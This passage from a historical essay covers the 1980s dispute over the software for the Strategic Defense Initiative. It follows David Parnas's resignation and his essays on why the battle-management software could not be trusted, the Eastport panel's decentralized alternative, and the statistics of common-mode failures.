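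The campaign against Strategic Computing may have helped DARPA. Roland and Shiman found that CPSR's opposition raised the program's credibility in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of the fighting machines CPSR warned about. In Congress, fear of Japanese competition mattered more than fear of automated war. A senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee urged DARPA to ask for substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

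There is better evidence that the campaign affected the public argument. Simon Worden, an assistant to SDIO's director, told the physicists' meeting in 1986 that critics had "correctly estimated the difficulty" of a ten-million-line program but had assumed the wrong design. By then officials were answering the objection about software in detail. CPSR deserves only part of the credit, since the Fletcher Report had stressed the difficulty in 1984 and *The New York Times* had reported Parnas's resignation on its front page.

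CPSR had its clearest success on another subject, the FBI's plans to expand a national crime database. It studied the plans in 1988, and the FBI then dropped a feature for tracking people's movements, including those of people who had not been charged with a crime. CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, later wrote that its report had received public credit for the decision. The database was an easier target than SDI because the FBI could give up one feature and keep the rest of the system.

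The end of the Cold War took away much of CPSR's original purpose. It was also short of money, and in 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation gave it $275,000 for work on civil liberties online. Winograd and Ornstein objected that this work depended on legal and social arguments, about which computer professionals had no special knowledge. According to Stanford University Libraries, which hold its records, CPSR grew to international prominence in the 1990s, with branches in at least 30 countries. But Finn and DuPont report that its registered membership had fallen to 1,800 by 1995 and never recovered. *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* (Schuler, 2013) announced in May 2013 that the association had dissolved. Schuler thought that its original concerns about AI in battle management and launch on warning were "probably still pertinent".

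## David Parnas's resignation and his eight essays

David Parnas, CPSR's best-known ally, had spent years writing software for the military. He was a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and an American citizen with a secret clearance. Other computer scientists knew him for "information hiding", a way of dividing a program so that people working on one part don't need to know how the other parts work internally. In June 1985 he resigned from the panel that advised SDIO on battle management computing. With his letter he sent eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the software.

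### The letter of June 28, 1985

Parnas began working for the Navy in 1971, when it asked him to review the design of a new computer. As Parnas recalled in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with *Peace Magazine*, he found the design "incredibly inept". He and his allies needed several years to get the project cancelled, because contractors and civil servants expected it to advance their careers. He later led a project to rewrite the navigation and weapon software of a fighter jet.

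In May 1985 the Defense Department invited Parnas onto the SDI panel. It presented the program to him as a way out of the arms race, according to Parnas (1987), in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI"). The panel had nine members, each paid $1,000 a day, according to Mohr (1985), in *The New York Times* story *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, but the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported ten members. Parnas attended the first meeting, spent two weeks writing papers about the problems he saw, and concluded that the panel would not solve them.

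Parnas's resignation letter to Commander James Offutt of SDIO is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, in a folder of White House papers titled *CHRON September 1985 (3)*. Parnas said he was leaving because the kinds of system under consideration could not achieve SDI's goals and because SDIO was the wrong organization to run the research. He could not "in good conscience, accept further payment for useless effort", but he wrote that he had no political objection and had never opposed military research. He based his conclusions on 20 years of studying software, including eight years of work on programs for military aircraft.

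Parnas also predicted that Offutt would easily find experts who disagreed. He expected some to want the money and others to enjoy the technical puzzles, and he admitted that both tempted him too.

Parnas sent copies to Reagan's science adviser on July 2, and *The New York Times* reported the story ten days later. Offutt told Mohr it was "probably true" that current techniques would not produce reliable programs, but said that SDI existed to find better ones. Offutt was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic testing. Charles Seitz, a panel member from Caltech, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was not convinced either that the project was feasible or that it was infeasible. In September a member of the National Security Council staff passed the letter and the essays to Admiral John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, who had "a particular interest in the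 software aspects" of SDI.

### Why software is unreliable

People expect a finished bridge to carry traffic, but they expect a finished program to have bugs. Parnas blamed this on a mathematical difference between software and most other things engineers build. He did not blame bad programmers, since the best in the world had the same trouble.

Traditional engineering deals mainly with continuous quantities, where a small change in the cause makes a small change in the effect. If a bridge sags 10 millimeters under 50 tons and 20 millimeters under 100, and both loads are within its normal range, an engineer can expect it to sag about 15 millimeters under 75 tons. A few tests therefore cover every load in between.

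A program moves among separate states, and the smallest possible change in its input can send it into a very different one. Suppose a program counts attacking missiles and stores the total in three digits. It passes tests with 10, 500 and 999 missiles, but when the thousandth missile appears, the counter rolls over to 000 and the program reports that there is no attack.

A careful programmer would catch that mistake. But a program with only 10 independent yes-or-no settings has 1,024 states, one with 20 has about a million, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Those 300 settings fit in the memory needed to store 38 letters of text. Computer hardware also has huge numbers of states, but engineers build it from many copies of a few small circuits and can test one copy of each completely. Programs lack this repetitive structure, so they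 can't be tested the same way.

Parnas recommended dividing software into small parts and analyzing it with mathematical logic. He thought both measures helped. But people still could not keep track of all the ways the parts interact, and the logical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program.

Parnas explained how people manage to produce useful software at all by describing programming as "a trial and error craft". In his account, most programmers learn to "think like a computer", writing down what the machine should do step by step. This works for short programs. Longer programs can reach the same point by many routes, and the programmer has to remember what each route implies. When several computers run at once, there is no single sequence of steps to think through. So programmers write something, then spend at least as much time testing and correcting it.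 Companies release a program when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level that managers can accept, and users find the remaining errors.

This account matters because it explains why programs need a period of use in which failures can be tolerated. It applies to every large program, including many that people rely on happily, so it cannot by itself show that SDI's software would fail. Testing is still useful, because although one test reveals little about neighboring inputs, many tests drawn at random from real operating conditions can show roughly how often a program fails. Parnas later applied this method to reactor software, but it could not be used in the same way for a missile defense because nobody knew what the real operating conditions would be.

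### Six properties of the missile defense software

In his second essay Parnas listed six properties of the battle management software and drew a consequence from each:

1. Nobody can know before the battle how the enemy's missiles and decoys will behave. But programmers have to make assumptions about targets in order to recognize them and filter out noise. If the enemy changes something on the day, the program may contain "subtle but fatal errors".
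2. The attacker may jam or destroy any part of the network, so nobody can say which sensors, weapons and computers will be working. Parnas had seen programs survive breakdowns only where failures were rare, independent and predictable from past experience, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions.
3. Nobody can test the system realistically before it is needed. Parnas knew of no large program that had gone into service without such tests. Even minor changes to the software of a military aircraft required ground tests and then flights, and bugs still appeared in combat.
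4. The war will be too short for repairs. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers. A battle of 30 minutes would leave no time for this.
5. The calculations have strict deadlines. Programmers usually guarantee that a program will meet its deadlines by planning for the heaviest possible load, but here the load depends on the attack, and the computing power depends on what survives it.
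6. The system will join many kinds of sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, and different groups will keep changing them. Difficulty grows with the size of a system, the number of parts that change independently, and the number of connections between them.

The list mixes two kinds of difficulty. Size, deadlines and changing parts make the software hard to write, and more money or better management might help with them. The unknown enemy, the lack of realistic tests and the lack of time for repairs make it hard to know whether the software works. Bowyer (2002) summarized Parnas's argument using only these last three difficulties in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide for teaching the dispute to engineering students. He noted that Parnas said in a 1985 debate at MIT that his argument did not depend on the program's size.

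Bowyer also offered an even shorter version, which relies only on the unknown specification: if nobody knows what the program has to do, nobody can know that they have written the right one. This argument would also rule out trusting the software of a fighter jet, because its designers don't know exactly what enemy pilots will do either. Yet air forces come to trust that software because the aircraft fly many missions and programmers correct what goes wrong. Uncertainty about the enemy is therefore decisive only when combined with a war that happens once and is over in half an hour.

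### Apollo, telephones and banks

SDI's supporters often pointed to large systems that had worked. Parnas answered some of these comparisons in an interview at a London conference in late August 1985. *Time Out* printed it in September, and the interviewer later reposted it as *STAR WARS TO OUR WARS* (2007). He said that the Apollo engineers could predict the moon's motion and that "there were no decoy moons to confuse us". He also said that the space shuttle had manual back-ups and was not launched by surprise. At MIT he added that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, but a president could not ask Moscow to postpone a war.

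The telephone network was a harder case because it was enormous and reliable. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, raised it on December 3, 1985, when he and Parnas testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985), Buchsbaum complained that some critics demanded perfect software. He said that a large system can compensate for errors and that the telephone network was more reliable than its individual components. Parnas replied that people had used the network extensively and that it did not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail.

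Barry Shein of Boston University thought the telephone network was less reliable than it looked. He wrote in *Arms-Discussion Digest V5 #68* (1985), an online discussion list, that a friend who worked on the network's software could fill an evening with funny stories about its failures. A caller cut off at a Manhattan pay phone would just redial, unaware that 25,000 other calls had been cut off too. This account is secondhand, but it fits Parnas's reply. Buchsbaum was right that a good system can survive errors, but the telephone company had learned how to build one from decades of failures that did little harm.

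Richard Lipton, a Princeton professor who had stayed on the SDI panel and had once been Parnas's student, preferred the example of banking. In the same issue, *Arms-Discussion Digest V5 #68*, Dave Caulkins of CPSR described their exchange at a Stanford debate on December 19. Lipton said that nobody had ever tested the American banking system as a whole, yet its independent parts worked together reasonably well. Parnas described a forged check for $38,000 that carried the magnetic code of one bank and the printed name of another. The banks sent it back and forth for a long time before anyone looked at it, and by then the money was gone. Lipton agreed, but pointed out that the banking system had not collapsed.

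Both men had a point. The fraud succeeded because the machines read the code while people read the name, and the fraudster noticed this difference before the banks did. But the loss was small enough for the banks to absorb and learn from. The comparison favors a missile defense only if the defense could be beaten this way a few times and still serve its purpose, which depends on what people want it to achieve.

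### The Navy's experiment with better methods

Parnas agreed that ordinary programming methods were poor, and he had spent much of his career on better ones. In 1977 the managers of two Navy laboratories asked him to show that the methods academics recommended would work on a real military program. His team was to rewrite an existing Navy program so that the Navy could compare the two versions. The project, called Software Cost Reduction, was supposed to take two to four years but was still under way when he resigned in 1985.

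The team wrote a complete statement of what the program had to do before designing it, divided the program into parts by information hiding, and specified each part precisely before anyone programmed it. They did all this for military software, and other projects copied their documents. They had not yet shown that the methods led to reliable code that would fit into the available memory and run fast enough. Parnas concluded that the methods reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither.

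Parnas also found that good design depended on having built something similar before. For example, his team wanted to confine the mathematical model of the earth's shape to one part of the program, so that later changes to the model would not affect the rest. This was unexpectedly hard because nobody had designed such a part before. SDI's designers would face such decisions throughout the system, and nobody had experience with a similar system. He expected only small gains from new programming languages and tools, because the existing ones had not been the main obstacle in the Navy project.

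"I am not a modest man," Parnas wrote, and he claimed to understand software engineering as well as anyone he knew. Yet he said he could not build the SDI system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

The Navy project is good evidence against the hope that better methods would make testing unnecessary. Parnas was trying out ideas he had helped invent, so he had reason to want them to succeed quickly. The 20-year forecast is less well supported, because one slow project in the 1970s and 1980s could not show what methods people would have in 2005.

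### Two meanings of artificial intelligence

Some officials hoped that artificial intelligence would do what programmers could not. "A human programmer can't do this," Major Simon Worden of SDIO said, according to an article by Herbert Lin quoted on Neumann's online list. Worden expected new AI systems to write the software and said that AI would also have to debug it.

In his fifth essay Parnas complained that people used the term for two different things:

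- "AI-1" is the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence.
- "AI-2" is a particular set of techniques, called heuristic or rule-based programming. Programmers study how human experts solve a problem, turn the experts' rules of thumb into instructions, and have the computer follow them.

A program can fit one definition of AI without fitting the other. A program that recognizes speech by calculating probabilities is AI-1, because only people used to be able to recognize speech, but not AI-2, because it doesn't imitate how people do it. Parnas also noted that what counts as AI-1 changes over time. In the Middle Ages people thought arithmetic required intelligence, but now they consider it mechanical.

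Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1. The researchers had studied the structure of a particular problem and found a solution that suited it, as good engineers do elsewhere. He found no general technique in this work that would carry over to battle management.

Parnas called the AI-2 approach, which builds programs from experts' rules, dangerous. The rules are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, so programmers improve the program by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they find a case the old ones get wrong. Suppose a program treats every very hot object as a missile. It reports a burning gas pipeline as one, so someone adds an exception for hot objects that stay in one place. The program now ignores the fire, but it may also be slow to report a missile that has just begun to rise. After hundreds of such additions, nobody can say what the program will do in a new situation. Parnas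 trusted these programs even less than badly organized ordinary ones, because "one never knows when the program will fail".

Parnas's evidence came mostly from his own experience. Whenever he had looked closely at researchers' claims for rule-based programs, he had found that the rules covered a few obvious cases and failed in general. The researchers gave spectacular demonstrations of the cases that worked and left the others for future research. People who praised expert systems always cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers. Parnas doubted that the task needed expert rules, since the machines consisted of well-understood parts, and he had read that the program had become a nightmare to maintain.

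Rule-based programming posed an additional problem for SDI because it needs an expert to imitate. Parnas asked whether anyone could look at objects coasting through space and reliably tell warheads from decoys.

The essay is strongest on this last point and on the effects of patching a program one case at a time. Its negative conclusion about AI-1 is less well supported, because Parnas had shown only that no general technique existed in 1985, and someone might still have invented one. Even then, its users would have needed information about Soviet decoys and a way to check whether its answers were right.

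### Automatic programming and proof

Others hoped for "automatic programming", in which people write the specification and a computer produces the program. Parnas pointed out that the promise was almost as old as computing. In the 1940s Saul Gorn wrote a paper called "Is Automatic Programming Feasible?" Programmers then punched holes in paper tape by hand, and Gorn proposed that they type short codes and let the machine punch the holes. Later, people used the same phrase for languages such as FORTRAN. Parnas concluded that the phrase had always meant programming in a more convenient language than the one available at the time.

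Parnas then argued that writing a specification is already programming if it describes the steps of a calculation, and that if it describes only the desired result, the program a computer derives from it is usually far too slow for a system with strict deadlines.

The claim about speed depended on the technology of the time, and a better program generator might have made it untrue. Parnas's final objection, that nobody had the information needed to write a trustworthy specification for SDI, would still have applied. Even a perfect generator would have built any wrong assumptions about Soviet missiles into the program.

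Parnas made the same objection to program verification that Smith made that summer, and added some practical points from his own experience. The proved programs he had seen were "well under 500 lines", compared with 10 million in the larger Fletcher estimate, and they did neat mathematical tasks. He had never seen a proof for anything like a model of the earth's gravity, which aircraft software needs. The most practical proof methods applied to programs that do one thing at a time, whereas SDI's computers would do many things at once.

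SDI's software would also have to keep working while the enemy destroyed some of its equipment. In 20 years Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure, and it rested on "extremely unrealistic assumptions". A proof that applies only while every computer and cable is intact gives little assurance that the software would work in a battle.

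McCarthy, the AI pioneer who had accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence, was more hopeful. In his *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), he wrote that if physics allowed a good missile defense, people could write and verify the programs, though it would be difficult. He expected computer-checked proofs to play some role, along with special efforts to avoid the most serious kinds of bug and many people reading the critical parts. Researchers later confirmed his view that computer-checked proofs could go far beyond 500 lines. But he did not explain where a correct description of the enemy would come from.

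### Research money and professional duty

Several people told Parnas privately that the software was impossible but that SDI should continue because it would pay for good research. He answered them in his eighth essay, which he said was not about computer science. He asked whether researchers could honestly take the public's money for a hope they did not share, but left that question to others. He objected instead that the Defense Department was bad at choosing research. He said the officials who chose projects were often neither successful researchers nor experienced system builders, so they relied on advice from people they happened to know. He noted that nobody on the SDI panel had built real battle management software and that every member stood to profit if the program went on. He wanted teams of scientists and engineers outside SDIO to manage any worthwhile projects.

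The essay relies on what Parnas had seen as a consultant and gives no figures or comparisons, so it is much weaker evidence than the technical essays. It matters more as a statement of what he thought professionals owed to the people who paid them. Stanford University's *Obligations*, a teaching page on computing ethics, condenses his later view into three rules: professionals are responsible for their own actions, they cannot ignore ethical standards, and they must make sure they are solving a real problem rather than just pleasing their superiors. In the *Peace Magazine* interview, Parnas said scientists kept telling him that SDI was "good for my laboratory", even though they knew it could not do what Reagan had described.

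Martin Moore, the analyst who had written software for destroying stray missiles at Cape Canaveral, thanked Parnas for drawing attention to the problem but worried about good people refusing such work. He expected that some automatic system would sooner or later hold life-and-death power over the whole planet, and he feared that second-rate people would build it if first-rate people stayed away. That worry is reasonable when a system will be built anyway, but the government had not yet decided whether to build anything, and Parnas did more than refuse the work. He explained his reasons to SDIO, to the president's adviser and then to the public.

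Parnas did not refuse weapons work in general. In 1987 he said that refusing could sometimes put the world in the hands of its worst enemies, and that he might work on precise weapons that spared civilians. By then his political views had changed, and he no longer wanted contracts from the American military, which he said was "not a force for security in the world". He said that SDI had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself". CPSR gave him its Norbert Wiener Award that year. He was president of the Canadian group Science for Peace from 1990 to 1993, according to his curriculum vitae.

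The order of events suggests that politics did not motivate the resignation, despite these later views. In 1985 Parnas had been working for the Navy for 14 years and expected to lose his military contracts by speaking out, though to his surprise he did not. He also told *Time Out* that he would feel safer if the government spent the money on tanks.

### "Cannot be built" and "cannot be trusted"

In August 1985 McCarthy repeated on a Stanford bulletin board that no principle of computer science ruled out writing and debugging the SDI software. Parnas replied that McCarthy was criticizing something he had not read. In the exchange, which Neumann published, Parnas said his claim was much weaker: "we cannot know that the program has been debugged". He argued that people could not be confident that the program met its specification, or that the specification was the right one.

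Proving that nobody could build the software would have meant showing that every possible program would fail, and Parnas had no such proof. To argue that nobody could trust it, he only had to show that every usual source of confidence was missing. At MIT he described this trust as roughly what people feel when they turn the key in their car and expect it to start. That is not an extreme standard, but drivers reach it by having started the car many times.

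Parnas was partly to blame for McCarthy's misreading. In the preface to the essays, he wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built", and he told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't believe anybody is going to build this thing." These statements make sense if trustworthiness is one of the system's requirements, because a defense that nobody can rely on does not meet them, even if it would have worked. Without that explanation, they sound like the stronger claim that no working system could be built, which McCarthy could easily attack.

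Parnas's opponents often answered the stronger claim as well. Bowyer summed up the MIT debate, with some simplification, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". Seitz argued that a well-chosen design would make the software manageable. Bowyer thought this did not refute Parnas's argument, because no one can tell from a good design how the system will perform in a war.

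Parnas's weaker claim, that people would never be able to believe "with any confidence" that they had succeeded, is also too strong. Engineers could have tested individual sensors and weapons, fired at a few real missiles, and run many simulations. Any failures would have revealed some of the errors. Good results would have justified some confidence, though not the "extremely high confidence" that Parnas thought the president's request required.

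Jim Horning, a computer scientist whom the panel invited to a meeting on August 13, reported on Neumann's list that the panel's members accepted much of Parnas's assessment of the state of the art. They agreed that present techniques could not produce the software described in the Fletcher Report, and that AI, automatic programming and verification together would not solve the problem. Because they wanted the program to continue, their agreement is strong evidence that Parnas had judged the techniques of 1985 correctly. But Horning had assumed that SDI would need more reliable software than a business does, whereas the panel regarded reliability as one of the requirements it could relax.

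### How much depended on Reagan's goal

Reagan had asked for a defense that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. A country that believed it had one could give up its own missiles, since it would no longer need to threaten retaliation, and would then depend completely on the defense.

The moderator of the Stanford debate put the Soviet arsenal at about 9,000 strategic warheads. If three independent tiers of defense together let through one warhead in 1,000, nine would arrive. But Parnas argued at the debate that nobody had shown the tiers to be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 20 chance of a software error that disables all three tiers and lets all 9,000 warheads through. A sensible government would need more confidence than that to scrap its missiles, even though the defense would probably work.

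In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) concluded that a defense people cannot trust will not let them abandon deterrence. At Stanford he added that the Soviet Union would have to plan as though the defense worked, and that its resulting decisions would be bad for the United States. The Soviet Union might, for instance, build more missiles. The United States would then face a larger Soviet force while still depending on its own missiles for safety.

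The argument about trust is much weaker if the defense has a more modest goal. McCarthy thought even partial protection would be good and doubted that anyone would ever be sure how well the defense worked. A Soviet general planning an attack would share that doubt. If the purpose was only to make him hesitate, a defense with an even chance of working might be enough, and the American government would not need to know whether it would work. The panel Parnas had left moved toward this more modest goal by proposing a decentralized defense that did not have to be nearly perfect.

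Parnas told the senators in December that his criticisms also applied to decentralized designs. He was right about trust, because spreading the computers out does not provide a realistic test of how they will perform together in a war. But whether the government needed that much trust was a question of strategy, on which he could speak only as a citizen. His main argument against the modest version was his warning about the Soviet response, and that argument depended on how Soviet leaders would behave, not on software.

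## The Eastport Study Group's answer: a decentralized defense

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, finished its report in December 1985. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired it. The other academics were Charles Seitz of Caltech, who compiled the report, Richard Lipton of Princeton and Alan Smith of Berkeley. Richard Lau and David Mizell worked for the Office of Naval Research, Bijoy Chatterjee worked for the company ESL, and William MacLaren was a retired Air Force general who had gone into business. Parnas had been the ninth member, which matches the count in *The New York Times*. The group met for 17 days during the summer, questioned SDI contractors and outside software experts, and ran small simulations between meetings.

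The group concluded that the software was within reach of technology "that could be developed within the next several years", provided that SDIO chose a design that kept the software simple. Its members were nearly as pessimistic as Parnas about programming itself. They expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write 10 million lines without an error, and said that many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were "literally decades behind the state of the art". Unlike Parnas, they thought a different kind of defense could work with ordinary, imperfect software.

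### Weapons first, software later

In early 1985, ten contractor studies for SDIO proposed ways to arrange the sensors, weapons and computers. The panel reviewed several of them and found that the contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something they could add quickly at the end. The contractors expected battle management to take less than 5 percent of the total cost, so they did not let it influence the rest of the design. The panel called this the "applique approach", a term from the Fletcher Report, which had warned against it. The panel judged that the proposed systems had enough sensors and weapons but were not feasible, because their software would be too complicated to write and impossible to test adequately.

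The contractors had also copied a model from the Fletcher Report in which every sensor and weapon had all the information it might need, including a shared file that tracked every object in the battle. The Fletcher study had used this model to estimate how much computing a defense would take, and cautioned that it was not a design manual. Such a file is hard to maintain because every change has to reach every copy, even while the enemy is cutting the links between them.

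A bank has to accept this burden because losing one small transaction makes its accounts wrong. The panel pointed out that a missile defense does not need a complete history. If radiation from a nuclear explosion wipes a satellite's list of targets, the satellite can build a new list from what its sensors detect next.

The panel expected designers to be tempted to return to complicated software, because interceptors and satellites are expensive and a program that wastes fewer shots seems to save a lot of money. It told SDIO to resist this temptation consistently, or the country might end up with a cheaper system "that simply does not work". It admitted that software experts would be at a disadvantage in such arguments, because they could offer only their judgment while the other side could quote savings in dollars.

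### Stations that choose their own targets

The panel wanted small groups of satellites to fight largely on their own, under a chain of command similar to an army's, in which the commander in chief does not direct every soldier's movements. It disagreed with the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which had written that the defense would need to respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions.

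The panel reasoned that missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, and that a station has no immediate use for details about missiles beyond its reach. Satellites within a few hundred kilometers of one another might pool their sensor readings every 10 milliseconds or so, to locate missiles more accurately than one satellite could. They would send a summary to computers higher in the chain, which would update the overall picture about once a second. Human commanders would still have to release the weapons, and they could arm only some of the groups.

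Stations that choose their own targets waste some shots, because two of them may fire at the same missile while another escapes. The panel simulated this for the boost phase and found that independent stations needed only about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones to destroy the same number of missiles. The panel thought simpler software was worth the extra shots.

The panel called this analysis preliminary, and the figure must depend heavily on how the stations choose their targets. If 1,000 stations each fired one perfect shot at a missile picked at random from 1,000, about 370 missiles would escape because no station had picked them. Coordinated stations could destroy the other 630 with 630 shots, so independent stations would need nearly 60 percent more shots. To reduce that excess to 20 percent with equal numbers of shots and missiles, the stations would need a sensible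 rule, such as firing at the nearest missile, or enough time to see which missiles no station had hit.

The panel did want one kind of coordination over long distances. During the midcourse phase, computers would project where the warheads were going and give priority to some of them, so that no single area faced too many in the last seconds. The panel expected this to reduce substantially the number of warheads that got through. But it also wrote that this software would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation, which made it an exception to the panel's answer on testing.

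### Sixteen hits in 20 tests

The critics' strongest point was that nobody could test the whole defense short of a war. The panel replied that nobody could test the whole American offensive force either, yet the government trusted it. The Air Force and Navy test missiles one at a time. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80 percent of such missiles would hit theirs in a war, because a malfunction in one missile does not generally cause one in another. The country also has bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, so a Soviet countermeasure against one of them would leave the others usable.

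The panel wanted a defense that engineers could reason about in the same way. They would test each station or small group of stations separately, and if each worked and none depended on the others, they could infer that the whole system would work.

This is the best reply to Parnas on testing, because it offers a substitute for the test that nobody could run. Its weakness is the ambiguity of "independent." A decentralized design can make stations independent in the sense that each does its job without help from the rest, but the calculation from 16 hits in 20 requires that they fail for unrelated reasons. Two pocket calculators with the same faulty program will give the same wrong answer even though they never exchange information.

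### A thousand interceptors

The difference can be large. Suppose 1,000 interceptors are each aimed at a different warhead, and each has an 80 percent chance of hitting. If their failures are independent, about 800 will hit, almost certainly between 750 and 850.

Now suppose that all the interceptors run the same program, which has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attack would trigger in every one of them. Without the flaw, they perform as before. The average number of hits falls only from 800 to 760, but there is now a 1 in 20 chance that no interceptor hits anything. The last row of the table shows the case where four companies each build 250 interceptors with their own software, and each company's program has a separate 5 percent chance of such a flaw.

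| Case | Average hits | Chance that every interceptor fails | Expected hits in 20 single tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 800 | Practically zero | 16 |
| One program, 5 percent chance of a common fault | 760 | 5 percent | 16 |
| Four programs, each with a separate 5 percent chance | 760 | About 6 in a million | 16 |

The last column is the same in every row because the tests do not trigger the flaw. It might take effect only when more than 500 objects are in view, or when the enemy uses a decoy that the programmers had never seen. A test with one interceptor and one target creates neither condition, so the interceptor hits 80 percent of the time whether or not the flaw is there. Neither 16 hits in 20 tests nor 16,000 in 20,000 would therefore be evidence against the flaw. If ordinary tests did trigger it, every interceptor would miss and the engineers would soon correct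 the program, so the shared faults that remain after testing are those that appear only in battle.

Even a flaw that turned up in tests could be hard to recognize if it came and went. Suppose it disabled every interceptor on one random day in 20. Engineers who fired one interceptor a day would see the success rate fall from 80 to 76 percent, but they would have to fire several on the same day to learn that the flaw disabled them all together.

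Herbert Lin of MIT raised this problem while the panel was still at work. He complained that an earlier table by Martin Moore, the analyst from Cape Canaveral, had assumed independent failures. Lin thought that if one platform failed, others probably would too. Moore agreed in RISKS-FORUM Digest's *RISKS-1.10* (1985), an issue of Neumann's online list, and gave the example of a new Soviet method of hiding missiles from the sensors. It might be unlikely to fool any particular platform, but if it fooled one it would probably fool many.

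Moore then calculated what would happen to 100 platforms after one had failed for such a reason. If the same cause had a 70 percent chance of disabling each of the others, there was a 51 percent chance that at least 30 would still respond correctly, but only a 15 percent chance that at least 35 would. At 95 percent, the chance of even 10 correct responses fell below 3 percent. Moore still assumed that the other 99 platforms would fail independently of one another, so his new table understated the chance of losing all of them together. He wrote that he "hadn't a clue" how common such failures would be compared with independent ones, and nobody else had good evidence about that either.

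Lin (1985) published *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* in *Scientific American* in December 1985. According to the article's summary, developing reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible", which is more cautious than Parnas's claim that people would never be able to trust the software.

### Different programs and simulated battles

To protect against common faults, the panel wanted different companies to build the stations with different hardware and software, so that an error in one was unlikely to be present in the rest. According to Dave Caulkins's account in *Arms-Discussion Digest V5 #68*, Lipton said at the Stanford debate on December 19 that one station could even have software written by the KGB.

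The last row of the table shows that using four separate programs makes total failure extremely unlikely. It also raises the chance of losing at least a quarter of the interceptors to about 19 percent, but a partial defense could survive that loss.

These figures hold only if the four companies make unrelated mistakes. The panel knew that they might not, and it recommended research on how often teams make the same errors in "N-version" programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a procedure picks the answer to use. Other researchers soon ran experiments on this question. The four companies would also have to work from the same American intelligence about Soviet missiles. At Stanford, Richard Garwin, the physicist who had proposed launching 50 unarmed missiles on warning, described a trick that could exploit this. The Soviet Union could fire old rockets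 as decoys alongside its real missiles, make the real ones stagger in flight so that they looked like decoys, and put warheads on a few of the decoys. That might confuse every station, regardless of which company had written its software.

The panel also wanted each program to check itself and neighboring programs. For example, a count of missiles could carry a margin of error based on how well the sensors agreed. Commanders who saw a count of 600 launches, plus or minus 400, would know that something was wrong with the data, while 600 plus or minus 4 would give them some confidence. This would catch a fault in one sensor, but not a deception that affected all of them in the same way.

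The panel relied on simulation for the conditions that single tests could not create. It asked for several simulators built by different groups, independent checks on each, and "red teams" to invent attacks. It wanted the engineers to introduce breakdowns deliberately, as NASA did when training for space flights. It also wanted university researchers to have access, because it thought people would trust the results more if the work was not "kept behind walls".

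Some of the tests would use real stations in orbit. Engineers would feed imaginary targets through a station's sensors and calculate the effect of its imaginary shots. This is much better than firing at one missile, since a station could face thousands of objects at once. The panel had warned that complicated programs often seem perfect under a light load and fail under a heavy one, and a test in orbit could expose a program that broke down at 500 objects. But the imaginary decoys would still be based on American guesses about Soviet ones, so Smith's objection to simulation applies. The panel accepted that simulation could replace traditional testing "largely (but not completely)".

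### What Parnas and Borning answered

At Stanford, Parnas replied to Lipton that a collection of separate stations is still one system, even if its designers do not call it one. He thought the job was so difficult that the defense would need all the information it could get, and the stations would therefore have to share it. Lipton suggested that a station with an extremely fast computer might not need to see an object from several directions.

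In 1987 Borning argued that a station that can fight alone has to perform all the functions of the whole defense, so each station raises the original worries about complexity and testing. He also argued that the stations would still affect one another. They would need to communicate to track targets accurately and to tell warheads from decoys. Even if they exchanged no messages, the explosion when one station destroyed a warhead would create noise in another station's sensors. Only realistic battle conditions would show whether the designers had understood these effects.

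Borning's objection about complexity is only partly right. A station that handles only its own area has fewer objects to track and no worldwide file to keep consistent, so its software could be considerably simpler. The station would still have to recognize decoys, and nobody had a reliable specification for that. His point about interference is stronger, because stations could disrupt one another in a way that no choice of software can rule out. Engineers could test for this interference by firing at several targets near two or three stations, but they could not reproduce the effects of hundreds of explosions.

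The comparison with offensive missiles has another weakness. In a test, an offensive missile flies to a known place, almost exactly as it would in a war. An interceptor is tested against a target Americans have built, but in a war it would face one the Soviet Union had designed to defeat it. So 16 hits in 20 tests are much better evidence about the offensive missile than about the interceptor.

The panel's proposals nevertheless changed the dispute. Lipton told the Stanford audience that he shared many of Parnas's objections to the Fletcher Report's design and did not expect that design to work. Major Worden, speaking for SDIO, said the office now believed that battle management was possible if the elements were independent. In a February 1986 memorandum accompanying the panel's report, SDIO agreed that battle management was potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to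 delay everything else.

### The debate at MIT

CPSR's Boston chapter had brought the two sides together at MIT in October 1985, before the panel reported. Michael Dertouzos of MIT moderated. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, spoke against the program, and Seitz and Cohen spoke for it. Bowyer summarized the recording in *Video Review*.

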